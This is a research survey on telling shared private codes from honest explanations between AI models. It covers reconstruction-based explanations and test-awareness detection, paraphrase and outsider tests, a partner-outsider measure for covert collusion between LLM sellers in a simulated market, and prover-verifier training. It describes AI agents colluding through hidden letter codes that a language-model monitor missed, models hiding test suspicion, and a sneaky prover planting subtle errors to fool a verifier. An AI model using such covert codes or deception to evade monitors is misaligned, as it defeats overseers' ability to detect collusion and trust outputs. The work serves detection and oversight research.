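Šekrst and Geld argue that even a description free of codes could pass the reconstruction test without explaining anything. They divide a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that characterises it. Suppose an explainer writes that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score,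 and a false claim in its place would lower the score only to the extent that its wording shifted the reconstructor's estimate.

In the edited couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld argue that this does not answer the objection, because the evidence came from the model's behaviour and not from the reconstruction score. The score would have been just as high for any wording that led the reconstructor to produce the same reconstruction.

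Šekrst and Geld apply the argument to one of Anthropic's main uses of the method, detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions suggested such a suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the figure. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary conversations. But a state that registered only the artificial format of the prompts would produce the same pattern, and the verbaliser supplies the word "suspects".

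Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise readers to look for recurring themes and to confirm findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld's strongest point is that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, because an auditor can check a claim about the text against the text but has no record of a model's hidden aims. They therefore want descriptions to list identifying claims separately from characterising claims, and to mark the characterising claims as hypotheses until someone has altered the state and observed the predicted change in behaviour. They also want reports to include the rate of false claims among those that can be checked, and stricter tests where a mistake would do more harm.

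Their division may credit the identifying part with too much. Dingeto and Denamganaï each tested claims about the text, which belong to that part, and the score hardly depended on most of those claims individually.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests bears on the question. They showed Qwen3-8B a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then a final question with the square next to a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the verbaliser's description whether the square had misled the model. The description therefore had to indicate why the model answered as it did, and the researchers could check the judge's verdict against the result of removing the square. Performance improved early in training,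 but neither further training nor any of their changes to the method raised it further. They think the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square, in which case no verbaliser could report it.

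## Tests that tell a shared code from an explanation

The researchers could remove the black square and find out whether it had misled the model. Most explanations don't allow such a check, but researchers can still change the message, or give it to a different listener, and see what happens to the answer. A private code and an honest explanation should lead to different results, though either test can go wrong.

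### Success without meaning

Suppose a sender looks at one of 1,000 photographs and sends one of 100 messages, and a receiver has to pick that photograph out of a pair. The sender has assigned the photographs to messages at random, ten to each, and the receiver has learned the list. The receiver has to guess only when the two photographs share a message, which happens about 1% of the time, and half of those guesses are right. The sender and receiver therefore succeed in about 99.5% of cases. They would do no better if each message stood for ten similar photographs.

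Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, prove that random messages can be an optimal solution to this kind of game. They propose a minimum requirement for meaningful messages, which they call semantic consistency:

average over messages of Var(X | m) < Var(X)

X is the input, m is the message, and Var is the variance. To pass the test, two photographs with the same message must be more alike, on average, than two picked at random. A random assignment of messages to photographs fails. If the receiver has to reconstruct the photograph instead of picking it out, every optimal sender-receiver pair passes, provided the receiver can learn any mapping from messages to photographs.

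However, a pair can pass and still produce explanations that no one else can read. NLAs are trained on reconstruction, and the pairs trained on synthetic stories still used words such as "mirror" and "paint" with private meanings.

### Signalling and listening

Two agents can also seem to communicate when no information gets through. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of neural networks on simple games. Each player chose an action, and a payoff table redrawn every round determined their rewards. Before acting, the players exchanged symbols, with no penalty for sending them. A player's symbols predicted its next action, so an observer might have concluded that the player was announcing its plans.

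The researchers then trained players while replacing each symbol with a random one before the other player saw it. No information could get through, yet the symbols the players sent predicted their own actions about as well as before. In the smallest game, the mutual information between symbol and action was 0.198, compared with 0.202 without the replacement. Each network used the same layers to choose its action and its symbol, so the symbol reflected the action by accident. When separate networks made the two choices, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

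Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages an agent receives change its behaviour. They measure listening by changing only the message and measuring how much the receiver's choice of action shifts. It hardly shifted in 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

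On film reviews, the listener sees only the message, so a high communication success rate requires both signalling and listening. On SNLI, the listener also reads the hypothesis, so it can earn part of its score without using the message. Even when signalling and listening both occur, that doesn't show that the words have their ordinary meaning.

### Changing the message

The table gives five tests and what researchers would expect from each.

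| Test | What researchers measure | With a code | With an honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the message | Change in the trained listener's answer | Large | Small |
| Mask the content words, then the function words | Which masking does more harm | Masking function words | Masking content words |
| Alter one claim at a time | Which alterations do harm | Altering false or irrelevant claims | Altering true, relevant claims |
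| Count how varied the messages are | Entropy of the words | Low | Higher |
| Give the message to an outsider | How often the outsider recovers the decision | Much less often than the trained listener | About as often |

Paraphrasing can cause a false alarm if it damages the content. Anwar and colleagues compared a light paraphraser with an aggressive one. The light one preserved the content of summaries 95% to 100% of the time. The aggressive one disrupted more kinds of code, but it also dropped details such as high expenses and negative cash flow. After aggressive paraphrasing, a model that used the summaries to accept or reject cases became less accurate and too ready to accept, even when the summaries contained no code.

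Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that paraphrasing barely affected answers to maths problems but lowered scores on open-ended instructions by 8%. Because the damage depends on the kind of text, researchers need to run the same paraphraser on messages that they know contain no code, and count only the additional damage to the messages being tested.

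Averages can also hide the few paraphrases that do serious damage. In the NLA study, Denamganaï found that the median paraphrase did little harm, but 5% did more than a quarter as much damage as substituting a description of another conversation. An automated judge had approved these paraphrases as keeping the original meaning, and reading them did not reveal which ones would do damage. They could contain errors that the judge missed or remnants of a code.

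Shuffling the words did about seven times as much damage as the median paraphrase. Denamganaï infers from this that any shared convention concerns word order. But shuffling also destroys the ordinary meaning of an English sentence, so it would damage an honest description too.

Masking creates gaps that the listener may never have seen in training. Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking out messages because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even when the missing message contained nothing useful.

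Replacing words avoids the gaps but creates other problems. Plausible replacements from the verbaliser might also be true of the conversation, so Denamganaï took words from descriptions of other conversations instead. Some of these were ungrammatical in their new place, some occurred in the current conversation anyway, and some were near-synonyms of the word they replaced. Denamganaï had to add a filter for each problem. Masking or replacing function words also can't reveal a code carried by content words such as "mirror".

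Researchers can detect a code that uses false details by altering one claim at a time, provided they know which claims were originally true. If changing a false detail makes the listener do worse, the detail gave the listener information that an English reader could not have obtained from it. If the listener does just as well, the result is harder to interpret, because the listener may respond only to the gist.

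One of Denamganaï's descriptions concerned trademark compliance, and the altered version said "copyright" instead of "trademark". Before any alteration, the reconstructed activation was off by about 22 degrees. Changes like this one increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording a description without making it false therefore harmed the reconstruction more than making it false with almost the same words. The alterations also need checking, because the judge found that only 48% of the attempts to falsify a single claim had changed the meaning. Some had only replaced "benefits" with "advantages".

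Variety, measured as entropy, is the weakest of the five measures. Lowe and colleagues point out that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening, since an agent that always sends the same word has low entropy but conveys no information. In Treviso and Martins' experiment, messages for film reviews had low entropy even though people could read them, while SNLI messages had ordinary entropy even though people mostly couldn't. A sudden drop in entropy may be a reason to look more closely, but it can't establish whether the messages are a shared code or an explanation.

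### When the partner is the better reader

The SNLI annotators served as outsiders, as do the human judges in prover experiments. Research on cooperative agents uses a similar test, in which researchers train several pairs separately and then swap partners. The difference between an agent's scores with its original partner and with a new one shows how private the pair's conventions are.

However, the outsider may do worse because it reads less well. Suppose the trained listener recovers 95% of the labels on film reviews and the outsider recovers 70%. The 25-point gap could come from a code, or from the outsider never having learned to judge a review from three words. Researchers can check by giving the outsider messages whose meaning they have verified, such as words chosen by people. If it recovers 93% of the labels from these, it reads well enough, and the gap probably comes from something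 private in the explainer's messages. If it still recovers only 70%, researchers can't tell from this test whether there is a code.

The check is stronger when one message contains both true content and suspected code. In Dingeto's stories, for example, the independent reconstructor still used the true details but mostly not the coded ones.

An outsider can also resemble the partner too closely. If it runs on the same weights, it may share the associations that make the code work, which would make the gap too small. Using an outsider from another model family reduces this problem, but that outsider is more likely to differ in reading ability, so the check on true content matters more.

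### The partner-outsider gap

A listener's answer may change after a paraphrase because the paraphraser damaged the message, and an outsider may do badly because it is a poor reader. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* combines the two tests to reduce both problems. Denamganaï paraphrases a message and compares how much the partner's and the outsider's behaviour change, so damage that affects both equally cancels out.

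In the simulated market mentioned earlier, three sellers and three buyers trade for ten hours. Each seller may send one message an hour to the other sellers. In markets with a code, one seller, the partner, has a private instruction to hold its asking price if another seller's message begins with S and to lower it if the message begins with L. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model. It receives the same role and public history, but not the private instruction or the partner's memory and notes.

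Denamganaï takes the prompts that the partner received during the market and replays them to both models, first with the original message and then with a paraphrase. Each reply counts as lowering, holding or raising the price, or withdrawing the offer. For each listener:

listening to wording = average over hours of ½ Σ |p(a) − p′(a)|

Here p(a) is the share of replies with action a after the original message, and p′(a) is the share after the paraphrase. The result ranges from 0, when the shares are the same, to 1, when the two sets of replies have no action in common. The partner-outsider gap, which Denamganaï calls PoPLi, is the partner's value minus the outsider's.

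Five replies to one prompt will often differ from the next five by chance. Denamganaï therefore asks for a second batch of replies to the unchanged message and subtracts the difference between the two batches. Suppose the replies for one hour are these:

| | Hold | Lower | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, original message | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Partner, original message again | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Partner, paraphrase | 1 | 2 | 2 |
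| Outsider, original message | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Outsider, original message again | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Outsider, paraphrase | 2 | 0 | 3 |

For the partner, the paraphrase produces a difference of ½ × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6. The two batches for the original message differ by ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, and subtracting that leaves 0.4. For the outsider, both differences are 0.2, which leaves zero, so the gap is 0.4. The measure compares each listener only with itself, so the gap isn't affected by the outsider mostly raising its price while the partner mostly holds.

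### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran ten markets under each of five conditions:

- Nobody colludes.
- Two sellers share a reward, but the messages are neutral.
- Two sellers share a reward, and one openly states what it will do with its price.
- Two sellers share a reward and the letter code.
- Two sellers have the code, and one also states an intention, which agrees with the letter in some hours and contradicts it in others.

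The coding seller's messages came from a script of eight short remarks, each with an S version and an L version that meant the same thing. A monitor reading only those remarks could not have distinguished the code condition from the condition with a shared reward and neutral messages.

Denamganaï stated two hypotheses and a result that would refute each. The first was that the gap would be above zero, with a 95% interval that excluded zero, in every market condition with a code. The second was that the interval would include zero in every condition without one. Denamganaï added that the outsider should respond to openly stated intentions, because an outsider that ignored all messages would also show no reaction to a paraphrase.

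These are the results for 40 replayed hours per row:

| Condition | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | −0.086 to 0.042 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.012 | −0.126 to 0.095 |
| Shared reward, stated intention | −0.100 | −0.224 to 0.000 |
| Code | 0.590 | 0.411 to 0.748 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.480 | 0.317 to 0.640 |
| Code, stated intention disagrees | 0.525 | 0.298 to 0.737 |

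The outsider in this table knew the partner's previous asking price. With an earlier outsider that did not know it, the gap for the code alone was 0.615. That gap came entirely from changes in the partner's actions, since the paraphrase did not change the outsider's actions beyond chance.

Both hypotheses held, but parts of the second held only narrowly. The interval for the stated intention ends exactly at zero, and the outsider's response to those intentions was small (0.052, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104). When Denamganaï instead classified each reply relative to the listener's own usual price, the gap in this condition was closer to zero and the outsider's response rose to 0.137. This second method also matters because the outsider raised its price in 89% of its replies to unchanged messages, so it had little opportunity to show a reaction. Still, the two methods agreed in every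 condition on whether there was a code.

A conventional monitor, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5, did badly on the same markets. When it read only the coding seller's messages, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody was colluding, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors. It flagged six of the ten markets that contained only the code, and never named the two sellers involved.

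### What the market experiment leaves untested

Denamganaï chose a first-letter code because paraphrasing destroys it, and in the later markets all 160 paraphrases changed the first letter. The experiment therefore tested the measure under favourable conditions. The partner had explicit instructions and the speaker followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show how well the measure detects a convention that two models develop in training.

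The paraphrases also depended on an imperfect judge, which recognised equivalent messages 81% of the time, just above the 80% minimum set in advance. It approved all 80 paraphrases checked in the earlier markets and 151 of 160 in the later ones, but it used the same model as the paraphraser, so the two could share a mistake. More reassuringly, when an unchanged prompt was replayed, the most frequent reply matched the partner's original action in 84% of cases in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones.

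In a market, a listener may understand a message but ignore it because it distrusts a competitor. The replay changes only the latest message, so it would miss a convention built up over several hours. The method also assumes that the pair doesn't know about the test or adapt to it.

Denamganaï proposes using several outsiders to find out where a convention comes from. One outsider would also receive a summary of the pair's earlier exchanges, and if the gap then disappeared, the pair's shared history would explain it. Another would run on a different company's model. If the gap grew with this outsider, the original one had probably shared part of the convention through its weights.

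Anwar and colleagues developed a related measure, the steganographic gap. It measures how much more useful a message is to a receiver that knows the code than to one that doesn't, on a task the auditor chooses. If a message contains decodable information that nobody uses, the steganographic gap can be positive while the partner-outsider gap is zero. The auditor also has to choose the right task, because the steganographic gap can be near zero on an unrelated one. Denamganaï's measure avoids this choice because it uses the partner's own actions.

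### When the code lies in the choice of true statements

An explainer could mention the acting whenever a film review is positive and the script whenever it is negative, while saying only true things about each. A paraphrase keeps the topic, so the test does not detect the code. Denamganaï shows that the partner-outsider gap has the same weakness. If both listeners respond only to the meaning of a message, and the paraphraser preserves that meaning perfectly, the gap is zero whether or not the pair is colluding.

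Giving the original message to an outsider can still reveal a shared code. If the explainer writes "The supporting actors are a little stiff" about a positive review, an outsider will probably guess "negative" while the trained listener answers "positive". But the two won't disagree if the chosen statements also happen to suggest the right label to the outsider.

Another approach is to check whether which information a system mentions depends on what it privately knows. But honest messages also depend on private information, and Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. They gave a small language model 64 synthetic incident records and asked it to report each incident's domain and severity, with a short summary. Each record also contained administrative details that the task didn't require and that the prompt told the model not to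 disclose.

One private bit among these details was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even without a code, the model's messages carried about 0.26 bits of information about it. In 18.8% of messages, the model stated at least one administrative detail despite the instruction. When the prompt asked for the details, the messages carried 0.74 bits. By another measure, open statements explained at most about half of the dependence, so much of it came from less obvious differences in what the model wrote. A detector that flagged any dependence on private information would have flagged this honest sender.

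Pandey and colleagues also prove a limit on audits that only observe messages. An auditor who knows exactly how often each message occurs and what the receiver does still generally can't determine how much private information gets through. For example, two senders might each use one remark in half of their messages and another in the rest, but only one sender's choice depends on the private bit. The auditor can't tell them apart without a trusted record of the private information behind each message.

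In explanation experiments, researchers do have such a record, because they know the text, the classifier's decision and every message. They can compare an explainer that sees the decision with one that doesn't, and measure how much more the first explainer's choice of topic depends on the decision. But an honest explainer also has good reason to discuss different things for different decisions, so any extra dependence would establish only positive signalling.

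Researchers could test whether the listener uses the choice of topic as a code by replacing one true statement about a review with another, on a different topic, that an English reader considers equally favourable. If the trained listener's answer changes and a capable outsider's does not, the topic is probably acting as a signal.

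## Prover-verifier training: how an adversary removes a shared code

The tests described so far check for a private code after a pair has learned one. Prover-verifier training is meant to prevent the pair from relying on a code. A prover writes a solution to a problem, including its reasoning, and a verifier, usually a weaker model, judges whether the solution is correct. A third model is rewarded for faking whatever signal the other two use.

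### A mark that anyone can copy

Suppose the problems are school mathematics, and a helpful prover can usually tell which of its solutions are correct. It starts the last line of the correct ones with "Therefore" and the last line of the others with "So". If training rewards the pair whenever the verifier judges correctly, the verifier soon needs to read only that word. Out of 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions, only the 100 correct ones have "Therefore" in the last line.

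A sneaky prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its incorrect solutions, and the easiest way to get one accepted is to write "Therefore". If the helpful prover marks its 100 correct solutions with the word and the sneaky prover marks its 100 incorrect ones, the chance that a marked solution is correct falls from 1 to one half, which is what the verifier would have assumed without reading anything. The next round of training teaches the verifier to ignore the word, so the helpful prover no longer gains by using it.

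The sneaky prover has to copy the mark consistently. If it marks a share q of its solutions, a marked solution from an even mixture of both provers' solutions is correct with probability 1/(1 + q). At q = 0.25 that probability is 80%, so the verifier would still benefit from relying on the mark.

Other features of a correct solution are harder to copy. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A correct solution multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9, then 5 by 9 to get 45. One of the sneaky prover's solutions gives the product of 5 and 9 as 36. Any solution that ends in 36, however worded, must contain a false step or leave one out, and a verifier that can multiply may notice. Once marks are useless, the helpful prover does best by showing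 steps the verifier can check.

The same process removes honest signals that are easy to fake. Knowing that the helpful prover is certain of an answer might help a reader, but a sneaky prover can claim certainty too, so the verifier learns to disregard such claims.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

Prover-verifier training comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier that the answer to a question is yes. A proof system is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

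*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) turns such protocols into a test for language-model agents. It includes an example with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The prover claims that two graphs differ in structure and not just in how their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one of them, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which graph it came from. A capable prover can always answer correctly if the graphs differ in structure, but can only guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The verifier follows a fixed rule, so the two have no opportunity to develop a code.

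*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the prover and the verifier are both neural networks that learn. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The same prover is therefore trained to help the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and to mislead it when the correct answer is "no". In collaborative training, the prover's target is always the correct answer. An explainer and its listener train this way.

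Whether this works depends on who chooses a strategy first and whether they know the problem by then. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight possible orders.

| Order of events | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sees the problem before it chooses its rule | 4 | It can choose a rule that gives the right answer to that problem and ignore the prover |
| Prover commits, then verifier, then the problem appears | 1 | The prover sends messages with no information in them |
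| Both commit at once, then the problem appears | 1 | A sound protocol is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover |
| The verifier commits first, and the problem appears later | 2 | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |

A prover that commits first does better by revealing nothing, which explains the second row. If half the answers are yes and the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If informative messages made the verifier 99% sure of the right answer, the prover's loss would be 0.01 when the answer was yes and 4.6 when it was no, for an average of 2.3.

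When the verifier commits first, a rule such as "accept anything with the mark" is a bad choice because the prover will respond by marking everything. The verifier has to choose a rule that still works whatever the prover does.

High accuracy during training doesn't prove that the verifier has found a sound way to check the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues point out that it may have learned to spot the prover's "tell", an irrelevant feature of the messages that correlates with the right answer. To test for this, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In a second test, they optimised the messages directly to make the verifier accept them. A verifier that relies on a tell should fail both tests, since the prover can learn to fake it.

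Their simplest game resembles the example of the marked solutions. The input is 0 or 1, and the prover wants the verifier to answer 1. The prover can send the token "1" only when the input is 1 and the token "0" only when it is 0, but it can send any other token whatever the input. Those other tokens can serve as marks, but only "1" proves that the input is 1. Anil and colleagues show that if every token starts with some chance of use, simple gradient training leads the prover to send "1" whenever the input is 1, and the verifier to accept only that token.

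In the frozen test, the verifier trained this way accepted every true claim and no false ones. The verifier from collaborative training accepted every true claim and every false one too. (The results table calls this a precision of zero, but a verifier that accepts true claims can't have zero precision. The caption's word, specificity, fits the numbers: it rejected none of the false claims.)

In a second task, the prover had to direct the verifier to a small plus sign of a particular colour in a grid of red and blue squares. The verifier could see only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign when there was one and of the most similar patch when there wasn't, and the verifier learned to reject the lookalikes. Against directly optimised messages, this verifier scored 0.99, while the collaboratively trained verifier again scored zero. These are toy problems,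 but the comparison is clean because the two verifiers differed in the prover's incentives during training.

Anil and colleagues note that the verifier might still accept false proofs that are hard to find. Freezing the verifier and attacking it can reveal a signal that makes it accept them, but if the attack fails, it may just have been too weak.

### The theorem for written solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, extended the game to language models that write out solutions. For a given problem, the helpful prover writes h and the sneaky prover writes s. The verifier gives each a score v between 0 and 1, and c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The rewards are averages over all problems:

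verifier's reward = −½ E[l(v(h), c(h))] − ½ E[l(v(s), c(s))]

provers' reward = ½ E[r(v(h), c(h))] + ½ E[r(v(s), 1 − c(s))]

The loss l is zero only when the verifier's score equals c. The reward function r must meet two conditions. First, a prover that fulfils its role, by being correct if helpful or incorrect if sneaky, always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Second, among solutions that fulfil the role, a higher score from the verifier brings a higher reward.

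Completeness now means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always scores them 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. By Theorem 1, the players are in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, provided that a prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions and the verifier commits first.

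To see why, suppose the verifier in the example of the mark gives a positive score to incorrect solutions that contain "Therefore". The sneaky prover chooses after the verifier, so it switches to one of these solutions and gains. The verifier now has a loss, which it could have avoided by giving every incorrect solution a zero. Its original rule was not its best choice, so the players were not in equilibrium.

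The proof assumes a sneaky prover that can find any text the verifier would wrongly accept, and a verifier that could in principle judge every solution perfectly. Language models meet neither condition, and Kirchner and colleagues say they have no guarantee of reaching the equilibrium in practice.

The theorem excludes a verifier that a mark can fool, but it doesn't require readable reasoning. The value of c depends only on the final answer, so a verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy the theorem by comparing answers, and the provers could then write nonsense above the last line. Readable reasoning has to come from the verifier's weakness, and Kirchner and colleagues do assume a verifier that can't solve the problems without help.

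### Features that an adversary cannot reuse

Merlin-Arthur classifiers apply the same idea to explanations made of selected features, as in rationale selection. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), Merlin selects part of an input to help Arthur classify it correctly, while Morgana selects part of it to make him give the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the selection, and he may answer "don't know".

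Their example is a set of pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea whenever the picture is of a boat and the sky whenever it is of an island. Morgana then shows Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and he calls it an island. To avoid being fooled, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin's code no longer works, so he has to show the boat.

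Chang and colleagues' opposing explainers rest on similar reasoning, but their proof assumes independent words and players that choose optimally. Wäldchen and colleagues drop both assumptions and give a bound in terms of error rates. It concerns average precision. To calculate this, take a feature that Merlin selected, find all the inputs that contain it, and count how many belong to the same class as the one he selected it from. With equally common classes, "sea" has a precision of 50%, however well it works as a code. The bound is:

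average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

Here ε_c is the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the correct class, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana gets him to give the wrong one, each for the class where it is higher. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. Researchers can measure all three on test data. The other two quantities are more difficult:

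- α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where she could use one of his features. It is low if she is worse at finding them.
- κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, is high if features that are spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

If Merlin fails 5% of the time, Morgana succeeds 2% of the time, and α, κ and B are all 1, the average precision is at least 93%. If κ is 10, the guarantee drops to 78%. If α is also 0.1, it drops to 27%, which is no help when guessing gives 50%. A low success rate for Morgana is therefore weak evidence of high precision unless she is about as capable as Merlin.

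A high κ can protect uninformative features from even a perfect adversary. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 pictures. In the first class, six pictures show one fish each, all different, and a seventh shows six pieces of fruit. In the second class, six pictures show one of those fruits each, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Any particular fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50%. Yet the strategy fails on only two of the 14 pictures, the only ones Morgana can exploit. (The category "fish" is informative about the class, so whether this counts as a code depends on what the reader takes the feature to be.) Complement control, in which a third model reads whatever the explainer left out, also fails on this example. Nobody can currently calculate κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues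 conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find such feature sets even where they exist.

They also tried to make Merlin hide a person's sex. Using census records, they trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised him for showing sex. When Arthur's training ignored Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so his choice of feature revealed the person's sex to Arthur. When they required Arthur to withstand Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made him hide it again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about the same as guessing, and the discrimination stopped.

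For this test, the researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records. If these had been included, Merlin could have used them to convey a person's sex, and Morgana could have done little to stop it because they really do correlate with sex. An adversary removes signals that exist only by agreement, but not proxies that are already in the data.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) suggests that a regulator could require commercial classifiers to work this way, with an auditor trying to fool Arthur to establish how sound he is. Wäldchen and colleagues add that the auditor's Morgana must have as much computing power as the company's Merlin. They tested the bound itself only on pairs of handwritten digits, where it held but was loose for very small features. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) has since applied the framework to concepts instead of raw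 features.

### The experiment with school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues tested their game on grade-school word problems with known answers. ChatGPT generated most of the problems. The prover and verifier were both from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier used in most of the experiments was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Both had already been trained on a modest amount of human-written mathematics.

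In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an even mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against this fixed verifier. A single model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its prompt, and the sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer. At the start of the next round, both models went back to their original weights, and only the verifier's training data had changed.

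The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a helpful prover's solution scores 0.8 above the average, it earns 0.8 if correct and −0.8 if incorrect. Any solution at or below the average earns −1, correct or not. For the sneaky prover, correct and incorrect solutions swap signs. This reward departs from the theory, because a solution that fulfils the prover's role can earn less than one that doesn't, but it makes both provers respond to the verifier's scores from the start of training.

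In the first round, the sneaky prover quickly found incorrect solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, it needed more and more training steps to do so. The two roles shared weights, which could have caused the slowdown, so the researchers also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the initial round, none of them beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three could still beat a smaller verifier, with a thousandth of the prover's compute, until round 4.

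The surviving attacks also became subtler. An early sneaky solution might contain several obvious errors, such as 5 × 9 = 36. By round 3, the sneaky prover wrongly multiplied 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's age in one problem, but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that the later solutions were mostly sound but contained a single flaw.

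The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and the prover produced weak solutions padded with phrases about defining "useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

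Prover-verifier training requires problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions the helpful prover should get credit for or which ones fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on such problems will remain legible on problems without known answers, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the approach from mathematics to checking computer code, using protocols that allow longer exchanges and more than one prover.

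### Human judges and the legibility tax

The human study tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check. Seventy-five paid contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper, and got no feedback on their judgements. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

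For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer, with no verifier. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, judges made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The prover had no listener, so a code between two models can't be responsible. The working above the final answer simply had no effect on the reward.

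With the helpful prover, the judges became more accurate and faster over the rounds. By the last round they did as well as with the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved considerably more problems. So the training kept the solutions about as legible as the original model's. Both methods used the same small penalty for drifting from the original model, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference.

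The legibility tax is the accuracy lost compared with training for correctness alone. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as training for correctness achieved. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correctness, which would put the original model at about 40%. The tax may be overstated, because training for correctness could have stopped earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose that point.

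They have weaker evidence for their claim that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. The judges' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell, but they may have become tired. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

### Did the helpful prover and the verifier share a code?

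The contractors were outsiders in the earlier sense because they had not trained with either model. They also received no feedback, so they could not learn a convention while judging. If the helpful prover had been getting high scores through a private mark, its solutions could have become more convincing to the verifier without becoming easier for people to judge. The judges' improvement is only indirect evidence against this, because a solution can be clear to a person even if the verifier decides by its first word.

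Researchers could find out by measuring Denamganaï's partner-outsider gap, with the verifier as the partner and the judges as the outsiders. Kirchner and colleagues didn't run this test, and they didn't set out to look for hidden codes.

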